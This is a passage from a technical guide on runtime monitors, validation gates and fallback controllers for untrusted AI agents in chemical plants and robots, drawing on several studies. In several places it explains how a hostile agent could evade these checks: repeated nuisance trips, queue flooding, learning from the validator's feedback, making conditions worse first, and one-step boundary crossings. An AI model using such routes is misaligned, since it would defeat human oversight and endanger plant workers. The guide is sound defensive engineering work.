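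Engineers can fit an interlock, a safety function that blocks the doser unless the cooling is running and the temperature is normal. It prevents some badly timed doses but does not protect against a buildup of unreacted feed, because the thermometer and flow meter can both show normal readings until a dose sets off the reaction.

Limits on commands also can't make an agent act. If the cooling fails and the agent never starts the standby pump, the gate has no command to refuse, and the plant depends on the operator or the trip. Koelemij adds that steps that are acceptable alone can be unsafe together. A limit on each setpoint's total change catches such a sequence only if the harm comes from moving one setpoint too far.

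An agent can use the protections to cause damage. If it repeatedly drives the reactor to 90 °C, the trip will work as designed, but the plant will lose a batch each time. Under the Los Alamos guide, designers are to specify the highest acceptable rate of unnecessary trips. This limit matters for safety as well as money, because operators who have sat through ten pointless shutdowns may be tempted to switch the trip off.

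## Fit the checks into the time available

Fixed limits act almost at once, but they let some harmful commands through. Catching those takes judgement from a simulation, another AI model or a person, and the plant may not have time to wait for it. Before choosing a check, operators need to work out how long it can take:

longest review = time to harm − detection time − time for the fallback to take hold − margin

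Detection time runs from the start of the problem to the first alarm that somebody can act on. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses the same definition, and counts detection without a timely response as evidence of diagnosis, not protection. The fallback is whatever takes over when the AI agent's command is not used, such as a simple controller that starts the standby pump. It needs time to take effect because the pump must reach full speed and cold water must reach the vessel. The margin covers errors in the other estimates.

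Suppose the reactor loses its cooling. The trip is 20 minutes away, the alarm takes 2 minutes, the fallback takes 3, and the engineers want a margin of 5:

20 − 2 − 3 − 5 = 10 minutes

The vessel is at 63 °C when the alarm sounds, 78 °C after a ten-minute review and 82.5 °C when the standby pump restores cooling. A rule check takes less than a second and a simulation perhaps a minute, so there is time for both. An expert who takes 15 minutes to answer is too slow, because detection and the fallback bring the total to 20 minutes, and cooling would return just as the trip shut the process down.

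Each degree the agent adds to the setpoint shortens the time for review by 40 seconds, and at 75 °C no time is left. Operators who need at least five minutes should therefore cap the setpoint at 67.5 °C, even though higher temperatures are safe while the cooling works.

How often the monitor runs also matters. If it reads the plant every five minutes, it may notice a loss of cooling five minutes late, which reduces the review time from ten minutes to seven.

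Some commands allow much more time. If the engineers have decided that a catalyst dose can safely wait half an hour, an answer within 15 minutes is fast enough.

### Plan for the slowest answer

An average response time is misleading here. Suppose 10 minutes are available, and an expert answers nine calls out of ten within 4 minutes but takes 40 minutes to answer the tenth because they are driving. The average is at most 7.6 minutes, which is within the limit, but one answer in ten arrives half an hour too late.

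Automated checks can also be slow at times. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, built a drone that queried a language model on a remote server for guidance. In 500 test queries, the answers took 3.1 seconds on average, but a few took much longer. They allowed 4.3 seconds for each answer, which covered 95 percent of them. No answer was late during their flights, but the drone sent a query only when it detected something unusual. Over 100 such queries, about five answers would miss the limit.

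Even the 95 percent figure assumes that problems arrive at random. A hostile agent could wait until the night shift, or send several suspicious commands at once so that the harmful one waits in a queue. If an expert needs four minutes for each, the fifth answer comes after 20 minutes. Operators should measure response times under these conditions and set a timer that starts the fallback if nobody answers within the review time.

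### Milliseconds for a robot arm

The same calculation works for robots, but with much smaller numbers. Suppose an arm is moving at 1 m/s towards an obstacle 0.3 m away and can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is v² / 2a, where v is its speed and a its braking rate, which comes to 0.1 m. It must therefore start braking within the first 0.2 m, which it covers in 200 milliseconds:

time to decide = (distance − v² / 2a) / v = (0.3 − 0.1) / 1 = 0.2 seconds

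The camera and the brakes use some of that time. If together they take 60 milliseconds, the check has 140 milliseconds left. At 2 m/s, the stopping distance would be 0.4 m, and no check could prevent the collision.

Nobody can approve a movement in 140 milliseconds, and *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that large AI models may also be too slow to supervise high-frequency control. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that even a correct decision can be useless if the check delays it. Checks that take better account of the situation tend to be slower.

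### A fast alarm and a slower judge

Sinha and colleagues dealt with this by dividing the work. A fast detector flags anything unusual, a slower language model assesses whether it matters, and a planner keeps the drone able to recover in the meantime.

The detector turns the camera's view into a short description, such as "a drone on the landing pad", and then turns that description into a list of numbers called an embedding. Scenes with similar meanings have similar embeddings. If the current embedding is too unlike every embedding stored from normal flights, the detector raises an alarm. The paper gives the detector's speed as 20 checks a second, but the timings on the drone's onboard computer work out to 18.8, and the whole control loop ran about ten times a second.

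After an alarm, the language model chooses between carrying on and one of several recovery routes, such as landing elsewhere or hovering in a holding area. It may take up to K steps of the control loop to answer, by which time a fast drone could have flown past its last chance to turn. The planner therefore calculates all the recovery routes together. Let uᵢ(k) be the movement command at step k of route i, let xᵢ(N) be the drone's position and speed at the end of the plan, and let Rᵢ be the safe region for that route. The planner requires:

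uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for all recovery routes i and j during the first K steps

xᵢ(N) is in Rᵢ for every recovery route i, where N is greater than K

Every recovery route begins with the same K steps but ends in its own safe region, so the drone can start recovering before it knows which route it will take. Before any alarm, the normal route must also share its first step with the recovery routes, so the drone never makes a move that leaves it without a recovery route.

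Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen region on schedule if a recovery route exists at the start and the answer arrives within K steps. The proof also assumes that the drone can stay in each region and that the planner's model of its motion is accurate. In the real flights, the model left out the extra lift a drone gets near a surface. That omission and a blind spot in the position tracking made the drone jump slightly before it landed at the alternative site.

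In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the region the language model chose. A planner that ignored the model's delay succeeded in 23 percent, and one that looked for a route only after detecting danger succeeded in 15 percent. These figures are strong evidence for planning around the delay, but they don't show that the language model chose well. In a separate test on written descriptions of unusual scenes, GPT-3.5 judged 77 percent correctly and GPT-4 judged 90 percent. But GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average in the drone's timing tests, so the drone flew with GPT-3.5.

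The reactor's operators could use the idea without the mathematics. After a loss of cooling, possible remedies include running the standby pump, cutting the feed and dumping the batch. Starting the pump and holding the next catalyst dose rule out none of these, so a simple controller can do both immediately while an expert decides whether to dump the batch. The operators also have to keep the dump available, so the agent must not be able to fill the tank below the reactor.

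### Thinking before the alarm

*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system from some of the same researchers that does its slow reasoning before anything goes wrong. During normal flight, AI models looked for landing places, which took 5.8 seconds, and listed possible dangers, which took between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds depending on the model. The drone stored the results, so after an alarm it needed only 0.011 seconds to check a location for danger and 1.28 seconds to plan a route.

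Stored answers can go out of date, and people still had to write the general strategies, such as landing on empty flat roofs. FORTRESS also treats each danger as a fixed area, which works better for a burning building than for a moving crowd. Even 1.28 seconds is more than six times as long as the robot arm has, so the arm would still need a simple automatic brake.

Newer work has looked for better ways to detect failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that covers two complementary categories of failure. According to Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, one part of Sentinel checks whether the robot policy's proposed actions are consistent, and the other uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. Their own system, ReAP, uses one network to look for signs of failure in the current scene and another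 to predict whether the proposed movements will lead to failure.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also predicts what a movement should do, but follows the whole task. For example, a cup on a table is normal before the robot picks it up but a sign of failure after the robot has supposedly lifted it. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler method. It estimates the task's progress from the policy's internal activity and raises an alarm if progress falls too far behind schedule.

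### Comparing monitors by speed and by what they recognise

The table lists some of these monitors from fastest to slowest. The times come from different computers, so small differences mean little.

| Monitor | Time for one check | What it can recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Progress probe (Bhardwaj and colleagues) | 0.026 ms after the policy has run | A task falling behind its usual schedule |
| ReAP, current scene (Liu and colleagues) | 9.7 ms | A scene that resembles past failures |
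| Fast detector (Sinha and colleagues) | About 53 ms | A scene unlike past normal ones |
| ReAP, predicted scene (Liu and colleagues) | 81 ms, including 67 for the policy | A movement likely to lead to failure |
| Foresight (Zhang and colleagues) | 184 ms | A mismatch between the robot's actions and the scene |
| Robometer, a vision-language model tested by Bhardwaj and colleagues | 550 ms | A visible lack of progress |
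| GPT-3.5 as judge (Sinha and colleagues) | 3.1 seconds on average | Whether something unusual matters to the task |

Only the first four could fit into the arm's 140 milliseconds. The progress probe takes almost no time, but it has to wait for the policy's calculation, which took 67 milliseconds in Liu and colleagues' tests. Researchers don't always count such delays the same way. STAC, an older monitor that compares several actions sampled from the policy, takes 0.4 milliseconds according to Bhardwaj and colleagues but 224 according to Liu and colleagues, who include the time to generate the samples. A time budget should use figures that include such delays.

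The time between checks also delays the alarm. Foresight runs once per group of movements, for example every 16 control steps. If a robot makes 20 steps a second, a problem that appears just after one check won't be checked for another 0.8 seconds. Once the check's computing time is included, the alarm could come almost a second after the problem started, about five times the delay the arm allows.

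Even when a check runs, it may miss the problem. In a driving simulation, Sinha and colleagues' small embedding model caught 69 percent of unusual scenes. A larger model caught 95 percent with the same rate of false alarms, but took 320 milliseconds instead of 28. Bhardwaj and colleagues set their probe to raise false alarms in 5 percent of successful attempts. At that setting, it caught no failures in the first quarter of the attempt and 64 percent by the end. Its alarms came on average 60 percent of the way through. They measured this from the start of the attempt, not from the moment something went wrong, so it doesn't show how quickly the probe detected a failure.

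The probe also did poorly when a real robot poured coffee beans, possibly because the spilled beans filled so little of the picture. On that task, it separated successful from failed moments worse than chance, but did well above chance when trained only on other tasks. With 20 attempts per task, neither result is very reliable.

Liu and colleagues ran ReAP on a real robot doing three tasks. The average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it didn't flag was about 80 percent. But they recorded the alarms without letting them affect the robot, so the test didn't show whether the alarms came early enough to prevent damage.

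All these tests involved accidental failures, such as a dropped book or a missed grasp. A robot that competently did the wrong thing might not trigger a monitor that checks for delays or clumsiness. The progress probe has another weakness against an untrusted policy, because its evidence comes from inside that policy. For the robot arm, the most dependable fast check is probably still a separate sensor that measures the distance to the obstacle and applies the brakes.

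### Ways to buy time

If a useful check is too slow, operators can sometimes change the task to allow time for it, most simply by slowing the motion. At 0.5 m/s, the arm's stopping distance falls to 0.025 m and the time to decide rises from 200 to 550 milliseconds. The camera and brakes take up 60 milliseconds of that, which leaves enough time to run a 184-millisecond check every 300 milliseconds.

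Slowing the arm reduces production, but the arm doesn't have to move slowly all the time. A 2 m movement takes two seconds at full speed, four at half speed, and two and a half if the arm slows to half speed only for the last half metre. But slowing down only near known obstacles doesn't help when a person steps into the path during the fast part. Sinha and colleagues' drone slowed down only after an alarm, which has little effect on normal flight but relies on the fast detector to detect the problem.

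The reactor's operators can't slow a runaway reaction in the same way, but they can gain time by running the reactor further below its trip temperature. Running at 55 °C instead of 60 °C would add three minutes and 20 seconds. The reaction would be slower, and engineers would have to check that unreacted feed didn't build up in the cooler vessel.

Another option is for the doser to add each catalyst dose in five portions and wait for approval between them. If the first portion causes trouble, the other four stay out of the vessel. This is safer than adding the dose slowly without pauses, because a slow dose continues unless somebody stops it. Each pause must be long enough for the portion's effect to show in the temperature.

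Splitting doses into portions makes each batch take longer, and some reactions may not tolerate the pauses. It also adds reviews, since three doses a day become 15 portions, more than the 12 commands the experts can examine. An expert could approve the first portion of each dose and leave the others to an automatic temperature check, but only if a small portion would reveal the problem.

Operators can also have an expert review a whole plan in advance. The agent might submit the day's three doses at eight in the morning, with the time, amount and required plant conditions for each. The expert could spend an hour reviewing the plan without using up any of the time to harm. When a dose is due, a simple program only has to confirm that the command matches the plan and that the temperature, cooling and total feed are within the approved ranges.

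By the afternoon, conditions in the plant may no longer match the plan. Narrow approved ranges would send many doses back for a new review, while wide ones would let a hostile agent create a dangerous combination that the expert hadn't considered. A robot's approved path can likewise become unsafe if somebody moves a trolley into it. Advance review therefore works best when the conditions are few and easy to measure, as with a standing instruction to start the standby pump whenever the main cooling stops.

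## Check each command before it is carried out

In software, a trusted monitor often has little evidence besides the AI agent's own output. A plant also has equipment lists, sensor readings, written procedures and simulations, none of which the agent has to supply. Operators can use these to check whether the equipment can accept a command, whether the agent has a good reason and permission to send it, and what the command will do. Each check usually takes more time and resources than the one before, so it makes sense to run them in that order and stop at the first failure.

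### Format and range

The simplest check is whether a command is well formed and within its permitted range, much like the first two stages of the dry-room plant's gate. It needs only a list of equipment and limits, but it doesn't show whether the command suits the state of the plant. In one case in *OperAItor*, a drum that collects liquid from the top of a distillation column was leaking, and the agent lowered the setpoint for the drum's level. The new value was in range, but it made the controller draw out even more liquid. The plant stopped at about 23 minutes, compared with 46 when no agent intervened.

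Checking commands one at a time also misses bad combinations. In *From Detection to Action*, language models ran a simulated mixing unit with a worn main pump and a bypass pump. GPT-4o-mini always switched on the equipment that the chosen route needed, but it often switched on the main pump too. Of its 184 activations in that scenario, 71 were unnecessary. Every pump it named existed and could run, so finding the mistake required comparing the whole set of activations with the planned route.

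A proposed robot movement can be well formed but physically impossible to execute. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) points out that a model with a low average prediction error may still propose such a movement, and recommends checking each proposal before execution.

### Evidence, authority and procedure

A stricter check requires the agent to justify the command on a form. The white paper by Misra and colleagues divides this check into stages, which *OperAItor* calls ADMIT (Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions). The table applies the five compulsory stages to a catalyst dose in the example reactor.

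| Stage | What the evaluator checks | For a catalyst dose |
|---|---|---|
| T0: record | The form is complete and refers to real equipment and rules | It names the doser, the amount and the readings used |
| T1: evidence | The readings are genuine, current and relevant | The temperature and cooling flow come from the plant's sensors |
| T2: hazard | The form deals with the danger that matters | It identifies a runaway reaction |
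| T3: admissibility | Authority, procedure, reversibility and recovery plans | The agent may dose in this state, and the earlier steps are complete |
| T4: consequences | The predicted effect is acceptable | The forecast stays below 90 °C |

Two further stages, T5 and T6, rank the commands that pass and keep records for audit. The ranking uses a score:

score = 0.15s₁ + 0.15s₂ + 0.20s₃ + 0.30s₄ + 0.20s₅

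Here s₁ to s₅ are the results for T1 to T5, each between 0 and 1. A command that fails any stage from T0 to T4 gets no score, so good results at other stages can't offset the failure. If they could, a command with a disastrous forecast and otherwise perfect results would score 0.70. The rule is sensible for an untrusted agent, which could otherwise use a persuasive explanation to make up for a dangerous effect.

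T3 depends on how much authority the operators have granted the agent. At the lowest of three levels, it may only advise. At the next, it may propose limited changes for a person to approve, and at the highest, it may propose actions within a fixed set and operating range. Operators can reduce this authority during a fault. Holding, verifying and escalating count as valid actions, so the agent doesn't have to propose a change to pass T3.

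*OperAItor* shows how the evidence stage can work. The software, not the agent, collects measurements and alarms in a log whose entries are cryptographically linked so that later alterations can be detected. A language model's diagnosis cannot serve as the required evidence. To change a setpoint, the agent must cite relevant readings and complete steps such as confirming that the controller is in automatic mode. To open the valve that vents the reactor, it also needs a recovery plan.

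Somebody has to write these rules. *OperAItor*'s map of its fairly small plant contains 680 items and 1,157 relations between them, and Vyas and colleagues consider this kind of work the largest cost of deploying such an agent. If a rule is bad, the evaluator will still enforce it.

T0 to T3 also do not cover what the command will physically do, and an agent can sometimes pass by correcting the form without changing the command. In one version of the *OperAItor* experiments, an agent whose form failed could correct it and resubmit the same command. This is reasonable if an honest agent forgot to cite a reading, but the evaluator also returns error codes and suggested remedies, which would show a hostile agent how to complete the form.

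### Forecasting the effect

A digital twin can predict a command's physical effect by simulating the plant with and without the command. This requires a good model, an accurate starting state and enough computing time.

In *OperAItor*, the twin simulates the next 30 minutes. It accepts a proposal if the disturbed parts of the plant return to acceptable conditions for at least two minutes, without breaking a safety limit or setting off a new high-priority alarm. If no proposal meets these conditions, the twin ranks the proposals alongside doing nothing, first by whether they avoid a plant stop, then by how late any stop comes, and then by how few problems remain. The best proposal goes ahead only if it ranks above doing nothing.

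ADMIT's T4 stage uses the same 30-minute simulation but a different rule, based on how close the plant comes to a limit. For an upper limit, the margin is:

margin = (limit − value) / (limit − normal value)

For the reactor, the margin is (90 − T) / 30, which gives 1 at 60 °C, 0.5 at 75 °C and 0 at the 90 °C trip. T4 refuses a command if the forecast crosses a limit, or if the smallest margin is more than 0.2 below what it would have been without the command. In the reactor, 0.2 corresponds to 6 °C.

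A forecast can include more than temperatures and levels. *From Detection to Action* also limits how fast, how far and how often valves and pumps may move, which could catch a series of commands that keeps the temperature steady but wears out a valve. But a twin can't predict harm to anything its model leaves out, such as a worker standing beside the vessel.

### Five validators on one simulated plant

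Two researchers at Imperial College London compared these methods in *OperAItor*. Both also helped write the ADMIT white paper, so they were partly testing their own framework.

Their simulated plant turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor, then separates the liquid in a distillation column. The model has 113 variables, eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms, five pairs of duty and standby pumps, and 11 independent safety functions, six of which stop the plant. The agent could change setpoints and the feed rate, start standby pumps and operate some auxiliary equipment, but could not alter the safety functions. The plant is hypothetical, and the researchers modified the chemistry so the reaction would run in a liquid.

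The researchers created 20 scenarios from ten faults, including failed pumps, restricted valves, a leak, a misleading pressure sensor and a loss of cooling. Ten scenarios had one fault and the rest had two or three. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20.

The researchers then tested four language models with five validators. One validator checked only format and range, which the table below calls "no validation". Each of the others added one more check: a second call to the same language model, acting as a judge; a digital twin; ADMIT T0 to T3; or ADMIT T0 to T4. An agent could make up to four proposals per decision. The experiment had two versions. In the first, which only GPT-5 nano ran, the agent could decide again every five minutes while the fault lasted. In the second, which all four models ran, it decided again only after a new serious alarm or pump failure.

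The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios, with the average time per decision in brackets.

| Model | No validation | Language-model judge | Digital twin | ADMIT T0–T3 | ADMIT T0–T4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | 9 (21 s) | 11 (29 s) | 5 (167 s) | 5 (42 s) | 6 (143 s) |
| GPT-5 nano, decisions after new events | 7 (8 s) | 6 (20 s) | 7 (118 s) | 5 (28 s) | 7 (99 s) |
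| Qwen3 8B | 7 (66 s) | 7 (96 s) | 7 (336 s) | 8 (219 s) | 7 (398 s) |
| Mistral 7B | 7 (76 s) | 7 (66 s) | 7 (405 s) | 7 (196 s) | 7 (361 s) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 (138 s) | 15 (164 s) | 12 (109 s) | 7 (90 s) | 9 (191 s) |

When GPT-5 nano decided repeatedly, the twin and T0 to T3 each reduced the stops from nine to five, and T0 to T3 took a quarter of the time. The judge increased the stops to 11. It approved some commands that led to stops and rejected others that might have helped. Since the judge was the same model as the agent, it may have shared the agent's misunderstandings.

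Validation made no difference to the number of stops for Mistral and almost none for Qwen. Most combinations of model and validator failed in the same seven scenarios, four with a loss of condenser cooling and three with a leaking drum. A validator can only choose among the commands an agent proposes, and in the four cooling scenarios, none of the single commands the researchers evaluated would have been enough.

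Llama's large improvement came at least partly from getting the agent to act rather than from blocking harmful commands. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing without a validator, but with T0 to T3 it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. The researchers suggest that the form and the feedback guided the model, although they didn't test this separately. An agent that wanted the plant to fail would presumably ignore that guidance.

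It is also surprising that adding a forecast to T0–T3 didn't help overall. Stops rose in three rows of the table, fell in one and stayed the same in one, even though the forecast came from a perfect copy of the plant. This may be because T4 refuses any command whose forecast crosses a limit, even if doing nothing would cross it sooner, but the experiment can't rule out chance.

The researchers ran each combination only once per scenario, so chance could explain some of the differences. There were nine stops without validation and five with the twin, a difference of four scenarios. If the validator had no real effect and four scenarios happened to come out differently, all four would change in the same direction one time in eight, the same odds as four coins all landing the same way up. Llama's fall from 13 to seven is harder to attribute to chance, since six coins would all land the same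 way up only one time in 32.

The researchers also paused the plant while the agent and validator worked. In the fastest scenario, a failed pump would have stopped the plant 414 seconds after the fault. Mistral with the twin took an average of 405 seconds per decision. On a running plant, even an instant alarm would have left the standby pump about nine seconds to take effect. T0 to T3 with GPT-5 nano took 28 or 42 seconds, which would have fitted easily. A faster computer would help the twin, because with GPT-5 nano the simulation took about four-fifths of the decision time.

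The financial results add little to these figures. The researchers estimated that validation recovered up to $265,000 of a $399,000 loss, but about 90 percent of that loss came from their assumption that each stop cost $20,000.

### A forecast gate on a distillation column

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, studies a single forecast gate in more detail. It uses a standard simulated distillation column that separates a mixture into two products. The lighter component should make up 99 percent of the top product and 1 percent of the bottom product. Every five minutes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes targets for both percentages, and an ordinary controller works to meet them.

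The gate simulates the next 30 minutes and checks nine constraints on purity, liquid levels, physically possible flows and compositions, and the range of the equipment. It separately marks any violation in the first five minutes, because no later decision could prevent it. If the simulation predicts a violation, the gate substitutes the last target it accepted. It also blocks a command if the simulation fails to produce a result.

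The gate greatly reduced the worst errors. After a sudden 20 percent rise in feed at one operating point, the agent without a gate went wrong in six of ten runs, treating the drift in purity as a new specification and moving its targets to follow. Rosenthal measured error as the gap from the true specification, added up over an hour. With the gate, the worst-case error fell from 11.46 to 0.774, or roughly from 20 percentage points to just over 1 on average. The ordinary controller with fixed targets scored about 0.38 on a wider set of tests.

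The gate limited the drift but did not reverse it. The first few steps passed because each forecast looked stable, so the last accepted target was already wrong when the gate began rejecting commands. None of the runs that Rosenthal examined returned to within 0.1 percentage points of the specification during the hour.

Adding one sentence to the agent's instructions, clarifying that it should hold the original specification, worked better. The failure disappeared in all ten runs, with a worst-case error of 0.126. Clearer instructions may therefore be a better remedy than a gate for a confused agent. A hostile agent could ignore them, whereas the gate doesn't rely on the agent's cooperation.

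### What the 590 refusals mean

Across a wider set of tests, Rosenthal's gate examined 1,839 proposals and refused 590. It refused 534 of these because the top product's purity specification, 99 percent, was also the upper limit. When the feed changed, the ordinary controller let the purity settle 0.004 to 0.063 percentage points above 99 percent, so the forecast exceeded the limit almost immediately, whatever the agent proposed.

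Rosenthal also reports that the gate corrected 318 "actively harmful" proposals, which seems hard to reconcile with 534 refusals caused by a badly placed limit. The two figures count the same 590 refusals in different ways. The 534 describes what triggered a refusal, while the 318 describes its effect:

- In 318 cases, the gate replaced a target that departed from the specification with the specification itself.
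- In 221 cases, the agent had proposed the specification, and the gate refused it and put the same target back.
- In 51 cases, the gate had no earlier accepted target to use, and the run ended.

The groups must overlap by at least 318 + 534 − 590 = 262, so at least 262 of the 318 corrections, or 82 percent, happened because the limit was in the wrong place. Holding the specification was still a good response, because the ordinary controller was about ten times better than the agent at keeping the column steady after a disturbance. But the same rule would have blocked a helpful proposal too. "Harmful" here means only that a target was off specification, not that the agent intended sabotage or that anyone was in danger.

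At one operating point, the badly placed limit made the column impossible to run. The gate refused the specification, which was the first command, so all 50 runs ended immediately. Rosenthal mainly recommends leaving a gap between the target and the limit. Here, aiming for 98.9 percent instead of 99 would leave a gap larger than the measured overshoot, although Rosenthal hasn't tested this change.

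The study reports that the gate caught 100 percent of violations. This is true by definition, because the same forecast determined both what the gate blocked and what counted as a violation. Rosenthal warns against treating the figure as a success.

### Horizon, margin, comparison and readings

Both studies use 30-minute forecasts, which are often too short. In *OperAItor*'s simulations with lasting faults and no agent, nine of the 18 plant stops came more than 30 minutes after the first fault, and three of those took nearly three hours or longer. A 30-minute forecast started at the first fault would have missed all nine stops, although it might have shown earlier signs such as alarms.

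Engineers should base the length of each forecast on the process being controlled. If a catalyst dose keeps reacting for 40 minutes, the forecast needs to cover those 40 minutes plus the time needed to correct a problem. Longer forecasts take more computing and are less certain, partly because the agent may send several more commands during the period they cover.

The margin has to allow for errors in the forecast. If the reactor's twin is usually accurate to within 4 °C, the monitor should refuse commands forecast to take the vessel above 86 °C. Normal operation should also stay well inside the limit, or the monitor will refuse good commands, as Rosenthal's did. An allowance for each command has to be combined with a limit on the total, because T4 alone would let the agent add 5 °C five times in a row and reach 85 °C.

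Comparing a command with doing nothing is useful because refusing a command can also cause harm. Suppose the reactor has lost its cooling, and cutting the feed would slow the warming from 1.5 to 1.2 °C a minute. The vessel would then reach the trip after 25 minutes instead of 20. T4 would refuse the command because the forecast still crosses 90 °C, whereas *OperAItor*'s twin would rank it above doing nothing because it delays the trip by five minutes.

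However, a hostile agent could exploit the comparison by first making the situation worse. It might stop the cooling pump and then propose dumping the batch, which would look much better than doing nothing. The monitor should therefore also compare the command with the best standard response, such as starting the standby pump. If that response would solve the problem, the monitor has no reason to let the agent destroy the batch.

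Finally, engineers have to decide what the monitor may read. Misra and colleagues recommend trusting information based on its source, and keeping live plant readings separate from old values, retrieved documents and the model's own claims. A language model used as a checker needs extra care, because instructions hidden in an operator's note or an alarm message could influence both the checker and the agent.

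*OperAItor* gave its twin the true starting pressure and the active faults, even in the five of 20 scenarios where a pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. This was an advantage, because a real twin would have to work out both from the available readings.

### Commands that an agent chooses to cause harm

Neither study tested an agent that was trying to damage the plant. The closest test was an offline one in *OperAItor*, in which the researchers' program submitted proposals that broke the rules. ADMIT blocked 12 of the 20 proposals. Of those 12, four tried to bypass a safety function, six requested venting or emergency cooling without the necessary evidence, and two skipped steps in a procedure. The program sent fixed proposals and did not adapt to refusals, so the result is weak evidence of how ADMIT would perform against a capable opponent. ADMIT's current test cases also lack a separate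 adversarial set, although Misra and colleagues recommend adding one.

A hostile agent would look for commands that pass every check, such as a normal catalyst dose after unreacted feed has built up. The agent could cite genuine readings of temperature and cooling flow, name the right hazard and follow the procedure, so the dose would pass T0 to T3. It would also pass T4 if the twin simulated the vessel with the usual amount of feed, because the twin would then predict a normal reaction.

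Engineers could close this gap by having the twin estimate the unreacted feed. The twin could compare how much material has entered the vessel with how much heat the reaction has released, using a feed meter and cooling measurements that the agent can't change. The engineers would then need to look for other dangerous conditions that the twin doesn't track, starting with those the agent's commands could create.

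## Decide what happens when a command is refused

When a monitor refuses a command, the plant keeps running. Reactions continue, tanks fill, and a robot stopped halfway through a lift still holds its load. Operators therefore need to decide in advance what the equipment will do instead, and to check that choice as carefully as they would check a command.

Some published systems send nothing in place of a refused command. Three of the four validators in *OperAItor* sent no new command once the agent had used up its four attempts, and left the plant to its ordinary controllers and safety functions. The fourth, the digital twin, could still send a partial remedy if it was better than doing nothing, and it then scheduled another decision ten minutes later. This exception is sensible because the plant stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios without an agent, and a validator that refused everything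 would have prevented the agent's recoveries along with its mistakes.

### Five possible responses

Operators have roughly five choices when they don't use the agent's command. Each is dangerous under some conditions.

| Response | Suitable when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the last accepted setpoint | The plant is steady and the setpoint was a good one | The setpoint has drifted, or a fault has made it unsuitable |
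| Switch to a fallback controller | The controller can still recover the plant | The switch comes too late, or the controller needs equipment that has failed |
| Move to a safe state | The plant can stay there until somebody deals with the problem | The safe period runs out, or nobody watches the plant |
| Shut down | Continuing would be worse | Stopping or restarting creates new hazards |
| Call a person | They have time to understand the problem and act | They are overloaded, or the plant moves faster than they can |

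In Rosenthal's distillation column, the effect of holding the last accepted setpoint depended heavily on what that setpoint was. After a 20 percent fall in feed, the gate held the original specification, and the median error was 0.061, compared with 0.198 for an agent without a gate. After a rise in feed at another operating point, the gate held a target that had already drifted. In one run, it refused the agent's proposal to return to the specification because the forecast included a negative flow, which is physically impossible. When the gate had not yet accepted any target, a refusal ended the run. This happened in 51 runs, each time at the first command, before anything had disturbed the column.

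Engineers could avoid that last problem by choosing a default setpoint before they connect the agent. The fallback should return the machinery to this default, gradually if necessary, instead of to the last setpoint that passed the gate.

A safe state is a condition in which equipment can stay for a stated time without causing harm. The time matters, as shown by a distillation column in Mississippi that exploded in 2002 after five weeks on standby. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), workers had left 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical inside and thought they had isolated the column, but steam leaked through the valves and heated the chemical until it decomposed. The board recommends that plants keep monitoring the temperature and pressure of standby equipment and specify in their procedures when to empty it.

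The right safe state also depends on the process. Cutting the feed would help the example reactor, whose reaction gives off heat. But the reaction in *OperAItor* absorbs heat, and the feed helps to keep the temperature down. When the pressure in that reactor reaches its first limit, the safety function therefore stops the heating and opens the vents but leaves the feed running. It restricts the feed only at a second, higher limit.

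Alerting a person works badly if they are already receiving many other alerts. Chemistry World reports that operators at a refinery near Toledo, Ohio, received more than 3,700 alarms, about one every 12 seconds, in the 12 hours before a fire killed two employees in 2022. The alarms distracted the operators and delayed their response to the critical ones, and the refinery did not shut down in time. A person can make a better decision if a fallback is already keeping the plant stable, so the system should start one whenever it calls for help.

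### The Simplex architecture and when to switch

The Simplex architecture is a standard design in control engineering for combining an untrusted controller with a trusted fallback. Sha and colleagues proposed it in 1994 as a way to try out new controllers on equipment where a failure would be dangerous. It has a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simpler controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that chooses between them.

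The monitor's main job is to switch while the trusted controller can still recover. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, demonstrate this with a pendulum that a motor has to balance upright. Its state x consists of two angles and two speeds. From some states the trusted controller can bring the pendulum back upright, but if it is leaning too far or falling too fast, the motor can no longer save it. Nobody can calculate the exact boundary, so the researchers fitted an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere, here in four dimensions) inside the recoverable region. The monitor leaves the neural network in control only while

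xᵀPx < 1

where P is a matrix that sets the ellipsoid's shape. The left-hand side is 0 when the pendulum is perfectly balanced and rises towards 1 as it approaches the boundary. At 1, the monitor switches to the trusted controller. It switches back only when the value has fallen below 0.1, because with a single threshold the two controllers might keep swapping places.

A single command can sometimes carry the system past the boundary before the next check, so the monitor should test the predicted next state instead of the current one. Nesti and colleagues recommend this but did not do it on their pendulum, because computing time was limited, the ellipsoid was conservative and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Skipping this step may be acceptable for a neural network that makes occasional mistakes, but an agent that intends harm could look for a command that crosses the boundary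 in one step.

For the reactor, the trusted controller could be a simple program that starts the standby pump. Cooling takes three minutes to return and the engineers' margin is five minutes, so the monitor must switch to the trusted controller by 78 °C, well below the trip temperature. If the monitor reads the temperature only every five minutes, the vessel can warm by another 7.5 °C before the next reading, so the monitor should switch at any reading above 70.5 °C. A real runaway reaction speeds up as it warms, so the actual threshold would be lower still.

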